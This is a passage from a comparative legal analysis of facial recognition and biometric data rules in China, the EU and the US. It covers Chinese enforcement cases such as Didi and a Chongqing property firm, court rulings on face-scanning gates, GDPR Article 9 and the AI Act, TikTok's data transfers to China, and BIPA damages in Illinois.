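On 21 July 2022, less than nine months after the PIPL took effect, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion US dollars. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, the maximum the PIPL allows for an individual. Webster (2022) translated the decision and a CAC official's answers to journalists in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*.

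The CAC found 16 violations, including the excessive collection of 107 million facial recognition records from passengers. These records may include several scans of the same passenger.

The CAC counted 64.7 billion records that Didi had handled illegally, of which only about one in 600 concerned a face. More than four-fifths were analyses of where passengers meant to travel, which Didi carried out without clearly telling them.

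The official mentioned face data, along with precise locations and identity card numbers, when explaining why Didi deserved a severe punishment, but did not say what Didi used the faces for or why it had collected too many. Another taxi company could not tell from the decision whether it may scan a passenger's face when the passenger opens an account.

The fine was 160 times the PIPL's fixed cap of 50 million yuan, so the CAC presumably applied the alternative cap of 5 per cent of annual revenue. It did not divide the fine among the violations, or among the PIPL and the other laws it cited.

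The CAC had opened its review in July 2021, reportedly after Didi ignored official warnings to delay its US stock listing. The official said that some of Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, kept the details secret, and said the punishment differed from an ordinary one. Other companies can therefore learn little from the 8 billion yuan fine about the likely penalty for misusing faces alone.

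### A property company's cameras in Chongqing

A much smaller case in Chongqing better shows how regulators treat an ordinary business. The CAC's notice of 15 September 2026 describes a property company that had installed more than ten cameras at its offices and stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces. It used the records to identify customers and match them with estate agents and others for marketing.

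HexCode mentions that such systems can be used for "channel attribution", which means working out who brought in a customer. For example, if an agent claims a commission for introducing a buyer, the company can check whether its cameras had already recorded that buyer.

The company had not told customers truthfully, accurately and completely why and how it collected their facial data, and it had not obtained their separate consent. The local CAC office ordered it to correct this, warned it and fined it, but the CAC did not publish the amount.

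HexCode calls this the first publicly reported case it has seen that directly involves Article 26 of the PIPL, the rule on cameras in public places. Article 26 plausibly applies, because it requires separate consent for any use other than public security, and marketing is such a use. But the CAC cited the PIPL and the State Council's data security regulation without naming an article of either. Its findings fit the general rules on notice and sensitive data just as well, and those apply wherever a company puts its cameras. The CAC may never have had to decide whether the offices were a public place, so the case doesn't settle what that term covers.

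The basis for the fine is also unclear. Under the PIPL, a company normally pays a fine for an ordinary violation only if it refuses to correct the violation, and the notice mentions no refusal. The local office may have considered the violation serious or relied on another law. It cannot have based the fine on the 2025 facial recognition measures, because they set no fines of their own.

The same notice describes a running app in Zhejiang that refused to record runs unless users granted it access to their location, phone and storage all at once, supposedly to prevent cheating. That company received only a warning. The difference is consistent with the PIPL's stricter treatment of biometric data, though one comparison isn't enough to prove a policy.

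*人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), an article based on People's Daily reporting, describes another business, a home renovation company, whose cameras recognised customers without their knowledge. The company could tell which of its shops they had visited, how often, and how they had negotiated prices. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said this clearly broke the PIPL's notice and consent rule.

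The Chongqing company did not have to file with the CAC because it stored too few faces. Customers are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a camera recognises faces, so regulators may have to find such systems through inspections.

### The 2026 campaign

The joint campaign that the CAC and two ministries launched on 2 April 2026 targets unnecessary face-only identity checks, but Sabio's translation shows that its scope varies by sector:

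| Sector | Where the campaign targets face-only checks |
|---|---|
| Education | School and training premises, websites and apps |
| Finance | In-person business, websites and apps |
| Healthcare | Websites and apps |
| Transport | No target specific to faces |
| Internet advertising | No target specific to faces |

The campaign therefore doesn't expressly target a hospital that makes patients scan their faces at the entrance, although the 2025 measures still apply to it. The omission in transport is more surprising, since railway stations and airports are typical places for face recognition. The campaign doesn't list housing estates as a sector.

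In August the CAC published interim results, reported in Xinhua's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026). Besides checking apps, the authorities had screened more than 90,000 companies and institutions in education, transport, healthcare and finance, found more than 12,000 problems and ordered the organisations to fix them. The CAC gave no separate figure for problems involving faces. A "problem" could be a school gate that accepts only faces or a hospital computer with a weak password, so the total does not show how many people gained another way to prove their identity.

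Observers disagree about whether the campaign marks an escalation. It followed a similar campaign in 2025, which the market regulator had joined, according to datenschutz notizen's *China's 2025 personal information protection campaign*. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) says enforcement is not intensifying and describes the campaign as the routine stage that follows years of writing rules.

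By contrast, in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, Luo (2026), a partner at the law firm Covington, sees regulators checking more closely what companies actually do with data. Luo identifies three priorities: data exports, apps and security incidents. All three can involve faces, but none is specific to them. The largest penalty in Luo's account of 2026 is the Shanghai authorities' 10 million yuan fine for illegal data exports.

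### Residents who sue over face gates

Residents who object to a facial-recognition gate often have to go to court themselves. On 29 September 2026, a case from Chongqing's Yuzhong district entered the People's Court Case Database, which judges consult when deciding similar cases. *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) reported the facts of the case.

A property manager told residents that it would install face recognition gates, and nobody objected. It then installed them at the estate's only entrance. To enter, residents had to either enrol their faces in advance or present an identity card and have the machine compare their face with it. A resident called Li reluctantly used the card, then sued to have the data deleted and to get another way in.

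The manager argued that the residents' silence amounted to agreement, but the Yuzhong District People's Court ordered it to delete Li's facial and identity card data immediately and provide another reasonable method. According to the database entry, the manager needed each person's separate consent, which a general notice cannot replace. Neither side appealed.

The gate still scanned Li's face when Li used the identity card. The card only changed the scan from identification to verification, so it was not an alternative to face recognition. To comply, a manager has to offer an option that works without a face scan, such as a key card.

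The court in Li's case ordered deletion without requiring him to show that the manager had leaked or misused the data. The Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court did the same for Gu Cheng, who had complained on appeal that the district court expected him to prove a leak he had never alleged. A resident's objection therefore seems to be enough to require deletion.

The alternative to face recognition can still be unpleasant. *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026) describes a resident who could enter her estate either by scanning her face or by using an app that showed her advertisements first. Users of such apps complained that the close button hardly worked and that they had to pay to remove the advertisements. A court might well find that such an app is not the "reasonable and convenient" alternative that the 2025 measures require, at least where the manager relies on consent.

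The newspaper's commentary also points to a different legal argument, based on Article 278 of the Civil Code, under which owners decide jointly on alterations to a building and its facilities. A Shanghai court has applied this principle to a new entry system, even though the manager had not paid for it from the owners' maintenance fund. Owners who won on this ground could stop a face-recognition gate for the whole estate, whereas Gu and Li obtained an alternative only for themselves. But the argument fails if enough owners vote for the gate.

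Individual suits also put little financial pressure on companies. Lao argued that the judgments in Guo Bing's case neither encouraged people to defend their rights nor deterred companies from violating them. The 2021 court interpretation has since made suing easier, and Gu recovered his lawyer's fees. But a property manager that loses may only have to delete one person's data and give them a key card, which costs much less than replacing the system. Comparable judgments about workplace gates are harder to find, perhaps because employees who sue risk their jobs.

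### Public interest suits

A prosecutor can bring a single public interest case on behalf of everyone whose face a company has misused. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, published six public interest cases on personal data. One concerned residential facial recognition, according to MLex's *China's top prosecutor highlights landmark public-interest cases on data protection* (2026).

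In the country's first civil public interest suit over facial information, the Guangzhou Internet Court addressed what a company owes when thousands of people have lost control of their facial data but few can prove a financial loss. Duan Liqiong and Tan Jingyi, who work at the court, explain its approach in *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向* (2024).

The defendant must pay damages if its conduct caused the risk that others would obtain the data and the non-material harm is significant and objective. Where the risk can still be removed, the court may reduce or waive the damages if the defendant takes remedial action on a scale that matches the infringement. This action can include publicizing its own case as a warning to others.

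Duan and Tan consider this more useful than simply holding the offender liable, because it also educates other people. That may be true for an individual with little money, but a company that profits from face data might risk breaking the rules if it expected to avoid damages through deletion and publicity.

The prosecutors' settlement over the Shanghai photo booth was similar. The company deleted the pictures and changed its terms. In both cases the authorities prioritized ending the danger over compensating the people in the pictures.

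### Stolen faces and false identities

Criminal cases mostly concern people who steal or trade data. 张 (2022) reported in Legal Daily that prosecutors charged more than 28,000 people with infringing personal information of all kinds from 2019 to October 2022. One of them, a software developer called Li, disguised a program for stealing photos as an app that rated users' looks. It copied 1,751 pictures from users' phones, along with more than 100 items of personal information, including faces, names and identity card numbers. Li released this version for free to show off his skills.

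In November 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate described a more organised group, whose members visited more than 500 villages in six provinces between November 2022 and September 2023. They offered to help older people activate their electronic health insurance cards, and obtained the names, identity card numbers and facial data of more than 20,000 of them. They used the data to open verified accounts with the payment service Alipay, then sold the accounts online.

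The group made over 1.8 million yuan, or roughly 90 yuan per victim. A court in Henan convicted 25 people of infringing personal information and sentenced them to fines and prison terms of from nine months to three years and nine months. The police imposed administrative penalties on helpers whose part was too small for a criminal charge. Some victims feared that criminals would use the accounts but did not know how to prevent it, so prosecutors then worked with the police and village organisations to find local victims and close the accounts.

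According to 浙江保密, the two offenders in the Hangzhou criminal case passed the shopping platform's face check with AI-generated videos, without needing to meet their victims. The platform's software presumably treated movements such as nodding and blinking as evidence of a live person.

Better software might help the companies that run such checks detect a generated video, as in the Hangzhou case. It would not have helped much in the villages if, as seems likely, the victims sat in front of the camera themselves, because their faces were real and only the explanation they were given was false.

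A company that approves a payment or opens an account based on a face alone therefore takes a considerable risk. It could also ask for a password or check that the request comes from the customer's usual phone, which would have made the Hangzhou fraud harder. The opening of a new account is harder to protect because the company has no earlier password or phone to check against.

These weaknesses also affect the legal argument for collecting face scans. A company that says it needs the scans for security should be able to show that they add enough protection to justify the risk of storing them. Face checks can still stop a thief who has only a stolen password, but the Hangzhou case weakens any claim that they are reliable enough to use alone.

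### Is enforcement growing, and does it reach the state?

The authorities choose which cases to publish, partly to influence other companies. In the Didi interview, the CAC official promised more publicity for "typical cases" so that each would serve as a warning. Published cases show what regulators object to, but they are not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to calculate how often companies that secretly scan faces are caught.

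Many of the published cases also lack the details companies need to compare penalties. Six of the ten cases in the CAC's September 2026 notice led to fines, but the CAC did not disclose the amounts. It also did not fully name any of the companies, so customers cannot tell from the notice whether the Chongqing company's files included their faces.

There is nevertheless good evidence that enforcement has grown in scope. After the mass inspections of 2025, the 2026 campaign expressly targeted face-only checks in three large sectors. Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reports that from 2020 to 2024 police solved more than 40,000 cases involving personal information. That figure is weaker evidence because it covers every kind of personal information and does not show whether the number of cases solved rose from year to year. The authorities have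 not published an annual count of penalties for misusing faces, which would be the most direct measure.

Critics can also argue that this enforcement spares the state. The Ministry of Public Security helps run the campaign, which does not target police use of face recognition. The CAC's ten cases from September 2026 concern nine companies and a hospital. The ten cases police published in August involve criminal networks, and the eight prosecutors published in November concern offenders such as data traders and private detectives. None of these cases includes a ruling on whether the police had searched or stored faces lawfully.

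The law makes such a ruling unlikely, since the PIPL often lets the police search for a face without telling the person.

The campaign does cover part of the state, including public schools, universities, hospitals and disease control centres, and the authorities have promised to punish "insiders" who leak data. In one of the prosecutors' November cases, a gang had sold household registration records, which the police keep in China. The authorities punished insiders who had leaked information, but the prosecutors did not name the organisations involved. The police may also discipline their own staff without announcing it, so the lack of published cases does not prove that the rules go unenforced within the police.

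The campaign may also increase the state's own role in checking identities. When the CAC announced the interim results in August, it promised to speed up adoption of the national network identity service. The CAC and the police ministry help run that service and would also have to oversee its use of faces.

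## The European Union: a ban with exceptions, and transfers judged by the destination

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers the French company's customers in France. China's PIPL lets a company use biometric data if it meets certain conditions, while Article 9 of the GDPR forbids that use unless an exception applies. The two approaches often lead to the same consent screen for a face template. They differ more over ordinary photographs, which the EU ban mostly does not cover.

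### When a face counts as biometric data

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data must result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and must allow or confirm that person's unique identification, as Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains. The article gives "facial images" as an example. Under Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by a technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. This condition is taken from the British copy of the text, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*.

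Article 9 adds a condition about purpose, banning the processing of biometric data only when it is "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" (*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*). Britain kept this wording after leaving the EU, so its regulator's guidance, ICO's *Key data protection concepts*, separates biometric data from "special category biometric data". A laboratory that computes templates only to measure how lighting changes them holds biometric data, but arguably not special category biometric data. The template for face login is both, because its purpose is to recognise the user.

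Face analysis normally falls outside the ban. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a set of guidelines on data protection, draws four criteria from the definition, and a skin-age app fails the last one because it doesn't identify anybody. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on video cameras that a shop that estimates customers' age and sex to choose an advertisement is outside Article 9 if it creates no templates to recognise them and handles no other special category of data.

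The selfie is still personal data if the user is identifiable, so the company needs an ordinary legal basis. Unlike in China, that basis can be the company's legitimate interests.

Chinese law depends more on the harm that a leak could cause, and the results differ in several common cases:

| Data | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Face template for login | Special category | Sensitive |
| Clear portraits with names and phone numbers, never used for recognition | Ordinary | Probably sensitive |
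| Estimate of skin age | Ordinary | Depends on the harm a leak could cause |
| Diagnosis of a skin disease from a selfie | Special category, as health data | Sensitive, as health data |
| Estimate of ethnic origin from a face | Special category, even if nobody is identified by name | Not a listed example, so it depends on the harm |
| Holiday photo of an identifiable 10-year-old | Ordinary | Sensitive |

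The EU's definition is easier to apply, because a company usually knows whether it is recognising people. But the definition barely depends on what a thief could do with the pictures. The Shanghai photo booth, with its 10,000 stored portraits, would probably not have come under Article 9. A European regulator would have had to rely on the GDPR's general rules on security, storage and legal basis, which would probably have been enough to order the deletion.

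### The exceptions

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists exceptions for explicit consent, employment and social security obligations, vital interests, data the person has manifestly made public, legal claims and substantial public interest. A company relying on an exception also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases.

The list of exceptions includes neither a contract with the user nor legitimate interests. This makes the EU stricter than China on contracts. Under the narrower reading of the PIPL, a company that needs a face template to perform a contract does not need separate consent. In the EU, the French company needs explicit consent for face login or an exception based on some other law. The employer with a store of dangerous chemicals would likewise need a rule in employment law, or a collective agreement under that law, that authorises the scan.

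Explicit consent resembles China's separate consent, so the consent screen that was valid for the company's Chinese users would need few changes for its French users. In both systems the user must have a free choice, which usually means offering another way to log in.

When someone posts a portrait, they make only the picture public, so the exception for public data does not cover a template that someone else computes from it. The European Data Protection Board takes this view in its guidelines on police use of facial recognition.

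The ban also applies to public bodies, and regulators have enforced it against them. In June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over the face templates it creates when people register for a public services card. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* says the department had nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop. The PIPL provides no fine for a state body, and the cases that Chinese authorities published in 2026 include no comparable ruling against a ministry.

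### Clearview AI in France

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of pictures from websites and social media, computed face templates from them, and sold police a search engine for faces. Several European regulators have acted against it. In November 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, ordered Clearview to stop collecting pictures of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it had, but Clearview did not reply.

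In October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview €20 million. It found that Clearview had neither people's consent nor a legitimate interest strong enough to justify the search engine, because people who put a photo online do not expect a company to use it this way. Clearview had also obstructed people who asked to see or delete their data. The CNIL gave it two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that.

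Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in April 2023 the CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million. The company has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. That argument is weak in law, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But the money is hard to collect when the company has no office in France. China would have much the same trouble collecting a fine from the maker of a foreign app with no assets in China. Clearview's legal cases in the United States, where it does have assets, went differently.

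### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It applies to developers who sell in the EU wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so a Hangzhou company selling cameras to German shops has to follow it. Four of its bans concern faces directly and have applied since 2 February 2025. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* reproduces the wording of the first two below, and *EU AI Act prohibited practices* summarises what triggers each ban:

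| Practice | Banned if | Outside this ban |
|---|---|---|
| Building a database for face recognition | An AI system scrapes faces from the internet or security cameras without specific targets | Pictures from people who agreed to take part |
| Inferring emotions | It happens at work or in education | Medical and safety uses; shops and consumer apps |
| Sorting people by their biometric data | The software infers a listed trait, such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Estimating age |
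| Recognising people from a distance | The police do it live in a public place | Recorded footage; a few serious cases, such as a search for a kidnapped child |

The first ban describes Clearview's method almost exactly. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, examples include collecting millions of social media photos without consent to train face recognition models. China's 2025 measures, by contrast, exempt algorithm training. But the EU ban refers to databases, and a developer might argue that a set of training pictures is not a database if nobody can search it for a person. The GDPR would still apply to the pictures.

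The third ban partly overlaps with a rule on analysing race and religion that the CAC dropped from China's 2023 draft on facial recognition. The Chinese draft also covered health. The European ban does not, so it does not prohibit software that looks for signs of illness in a face.

China has no real counterpart to the fourth rule. Even in the permitted cases, the police need a national law that allows the search and, except in an emergency, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban is also quite narrow, and doesn't cover a detective who runs last week's station footage through the same software or a supermarket that recognises suspected thieves at the door. The supermarket would instead have to comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, and it is unlikely to get explicit consent from suspected thieves.

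### High-risk systems and the new dates

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems. For faces, these include permitted systems that identify people from a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or recognise emotions. The duties do not apply to one-to-one verification, such as the French company's face login, or to a skin-age estimate.

Makers of high-risk systems must assess risks, test their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Nobody may act on a match from remote identification until at least two competent people separately confirm it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities. In the earlier example of a shop that wrongly flags 49 visitors a day, two employees would have to check each match before anyone approached the visitor. This could prevent many of the mistakes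 but would make the system expensive to run.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI built into certain products with their own safety rules, such as toys, has until August 2028.

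The delay may matter for longer than 16 months. The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design. A company with a face search product that might not meet those duties therefore has a reason to start selling it before December 2027.

The omnibus left the four bans in place and added two, against AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent. The new bans are probably the most important in the Act for makers of face-swap apps. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as their starting date. On the same day, generators already on the market before August 2026 had to start marking synthetic images, video and sound. China's detailed labelling rules had by then applied for 15 months.

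Another change could help with the uneven error rates of face recognition. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the new Article 4a allows developers, in exceptional cases, to use special categories of data to find and correct bias, and that this permission is no longer limited to the makers of high-risk systems. A developer could, for example, record the ethnic origin of people in test pictures to see whether the software confuses some groups more often. It would have to show that it needs the data, pseudonymise them (replace names with codes) and delete them afterwards.

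### The proposed changes to the GDPR

A second omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself by adding two exceptions to Article 9. One would allow biometric verification where the data stay under the person's sole control, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus*. The other would allow some use of special categories of data in developing and running AI systems, under fairly strict conditions.

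The first exception would suit a phone that stores the user's face template and tells an app only whether the face matched. The French company could offer face login this way without relying on explicit consent. The exception would not help a company that stores templates on its own server, or a shop that searches a set of faces. China's Article 8 also favours storage on the device but does not remove the need for consent.

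Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the verification exception and asked for improvements to the one for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, both bodies also wanted the preamble to make clear that companies should use a less intrusive method of verification where reasonable. That would restore part of the necessity test that the exception might otherwise weaken.

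They objected much more strongly to a narrower definition of personal data, under which a contractor with a million face templates but no names might have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it. Most governments seem to have agreed, since the compromise text that the Council of the EU discussed in April 2026 left out the narrower definition.

In June the European Parliament was still working out its position, and talks between the two institutions had not begun, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the GDPR's 2018 biometric rules still apply, and a company that relies on the proposed exception today is breaking them.

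### Sending faces out of the EU

China's rules on data exports depend first on how many people's data a company wants to export and how sensitive the data are, while the EU's depend on where the data are going. Transfers are simplest to countries that the European Commission has found to protect personal data adequately. In May 2025 there were 15 such countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, though the American decision covers only companies that have joined a special scheme. A French company can send face templates to Tokyo much as it would send them to Madrid, provided the processing itself is lawful.

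China is not on the list. To send data to such countries, most companies use standard contractual clauses, a model contract from the Commission. In the *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that an exporter using these clauses must also check whether the law of the destination would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) says the exporter must "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" a level of protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. If local law falls short, the company has to add safeguards, such as encryption with a key that stays in Europe, or not send the data.

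Article 49 of the GDPR allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or sufficient safeguards, including when the person explicitly consents after being warned of the risks, or when the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person. A French hotel group could use the contract exception to send a guest's name to a hotel in Myanmar, which is the same result the Guangzhou Internet Court reached under the PIPL. However, the GDPR exception is meant for occasional transfers, while China's contract exemption has no such limit and can cover 50,000 bank customers.

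The same four exports show how little the two systems have in common:

| Export to a company in the same group | From the EU | From China |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 names and phone numbers, to a country without an adequacy decision | Standard clauses and an assessment of local law | No route needed |
| 50 face templates, to the same country | The same | Standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
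| 12,000 face templates, to the same country | The same | Security assessment by the CAC |
| 12,000 face templates, to Japan | No clauses needed | Security assessment by the CAC |

The CAC's security assessment also covers the law of the recipient's country, as does the impact assessment for a Chinese standard contract, so the contrast is only partial. The larger difference is that a European exporter judges foreign law itself. It files nothing with the regulator and can start at once, but it may learn years later that it judged wrongly. A Chinese exporter with 12,000 templates has to wait for an official decision, but an approval then lasts three years.

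A company active in both China and the EU can face both sets of rules for one picture. If the French company rates a Chinese user's selfie in Paris, the GDPR applies to that work because the company is established in France, regardless of the user's nationality. Sending the result to its Shanghai subsidiary is then a transfer from the EU to China and must meet the GDPR's transfer rules, just as sending the selfie to Paris had to meet China's.

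### TikTok

The Irish decision against TikTok in May 2025 shows how hard it is to meet the European test when data is transferred to China. The same test applies to face templates, although the decision was not specifically about them.

TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, stored European users' data in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* explains that ByteDance staff in China could open the data remotely for work such as research, customer support and content moderation. The regulator treated this access as a transfer to China, just as the CAC treats remote access from abroad as an export.

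TikTok had signed the standard clauses and assessed Chinese law with the help of a Chinese law firm. In that assessment, it accepted that several statutes, including the Anti-Terrorism Law, the Counter-Espionage Law, the National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law, differ materially from EU standards. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to data its staff only viewed from China. The regulator found that TikTok had not demonstrated this and could not choose effective safeguards without an adequate assessment.

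The fine was €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not name China or explain the remote access. The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers. TikTok had told the inquiry throughout that it stored no European data in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that some had been on servers there. The regulator opened a second inquiry that July.

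TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the transfer ban. It thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to calculate. According to RTÉ, the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026.

On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data are safe. The judge held that the company's assessment must be adequate and that the regulator may examine it. The regulator can find a breach based on a gap in that assessment, without studying Chinese law independently.

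However, the court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why TikTok's new privacy measures, known as Project Clover, made no difference to the orders. The court therefore cancelled the orders on the transfers and told the regulator to reconsider the matter. TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

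The June judgment confirmed that the regulator could fine TikTok but left the amount for later, McCann FitzGerald notes, so Stanciuc's report that the fine stands is only partly right. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Such references usually take more than a year. TikTok does not have to pay while its appeal is pending, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. In December 2026, TikTok had lost on the law, but the fine was not final and its transfers were not banned.

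The judgment does not make every transfer to China unlawful. The regulator found TikTok's proof inadequate, and another company might offer better proof, especially if nobody in China can read the data. This would be of little use to a skin app whose engineers in Shanghai need to look at German users' selfies, because encryption protects a picture only until someone opens it. The PIPL would not help much either, because it restricts what the Shanghai company may do with the selfies, while the European concern is mainly what the Chinese state could demand from the company.

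The European approach usefully protects one person as well as a million, and it covers the risk from the destination country's laws, which a threshold based on the number of people misses. But it also relies on a private company to assess a foreign state's intelligence laws. TikTok failed to do this to the regulator's satisfaction, even with help from a leading Chinese law firm. A firm with 30 employees is unlikely to do better, and may just sign the clauses and hope that no regulator asks for the assessment.

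## The United States: state biometric laws and a federal limit on bulk data going to China

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the rules on faces depend heavily on where a person lives. Illinois lets people sue companies that scan their faces without written permission. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can sue under it. About twenty other states have general privacy laws that treat biometric data as sensitive, and regulators normally enforce them. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and since April 2025 the Justice Department has limited the flow of Americans' biometric data to China and five other countries.

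### The Illinois Act

Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, when large companies were testing payment by fingerprint in Chicago's grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The legislature argued mainly that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint or face.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, a company must get a written release before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". The release can be signed electronically. Before collecting the scan, the company must also tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the scan. It must publish a retention schedule and delete the data when the original purpose ends or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit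 from them, even with the person's consent. It may share the data if the person agrees, and in a few other cases, such as under a warrant.

The written release resembles China's separate consent, but BIPA does not require the company to show that it needs the scan. An Illinois employer may make signing the release a condition of employment, and a gym may turn away people who refuse to sign. In China, both would have to show a sufficient need, and a gym that relied on consent would have to offer another way to enter.

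BIPA also has large gaps. It does not apply to state and local governments, contractors working for them, or financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law. The Act therefore does not cover the Chicago police or a Chicago bank that offers face login. China's PIPL, as written, applies to both government bodies and financial institutions.

### What 100,000 scans cost

A person who wins a BIPA case can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it is higher, plus lawyers' fees. Two Illinois Supreme Court decisions greatly increased what companies could owe. The first, in 2019, involved an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that his mother could sue without having to show that the scan had done any harm. Guo Bing, who sued the Hangzhou wildlife park over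 its annual pass the same year, recovered 1,038 yuan. In 2023, in a case against the burger chain White Castle, the court held that a new claim arises each time a company scans or transmits the data. White Castle had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for 9,500 workers. The court added that damages seemed to be discretionary and suggested that the legislature clarify the law.

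The legislature did so in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one recovery. For an employer that scanned 1,000 workers' faces 100 times each without a release, the difference is a factor of 100:

| | One recovery per scan | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recoveries | 100,000 | 1,000 |
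| Negligent, $1,000 each | $100 million | $1 million |
| Intentional or reckless, $5,000 each | $500 million | $5 million |

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided that the lower figure also applies to cases workers had filed before the amendment. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, describe the case of Reginald Clay, who alleged that the railway company Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies normally covers pending cases, but a change to people's rights and duties does not. The workers argued that removing millions of dollars of liability changed the parties' rights and duties. The court disagreed because the legislature had amended only the section on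 damages, not the companies' duties.

Clay never had a firm right to $7.5 million, because damages were discretionary, though the workers' objection is understandable. The ruling does not bind Illinois's own courts. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that several state courts had already reached the opposite conclusion, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* says the state's appeals courts had yet to address the issue. Workers with old claims therefore have good reason to prefer a state court. Even so, experts expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

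Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, put the new maximum at $5,000 per person. That looks slightly too low, because the amendment limits recoveries for collection and for disclosure in separate paragraphs and counts disclosures to each recipient separately. If the employer also sent the templates to a payroll company without consent, each worker could probably claim twice, which would bring the total to $2 million or $10 million.

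### Virtual try-on and other face analysis

BIPA protects two kinds of data. "Biometric information" must be "used to identify an individual", but the definition of "biometric identifier" lists a scan of face geometry without mentioning the scan's purpose. People can therefore try to sue over software that maps a face only to show how a pair of glasses would look on it.

Amazon offered such a feature for products including lipsticks and eyeglasses. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of hundreds of thousands of users (Maatman and Zmick, 2025, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*). The court has not decided whether Amazon broke the law. If a class of 200,000 people won, damages for negligence alone could reach $200 million, even if each person recovered only once.

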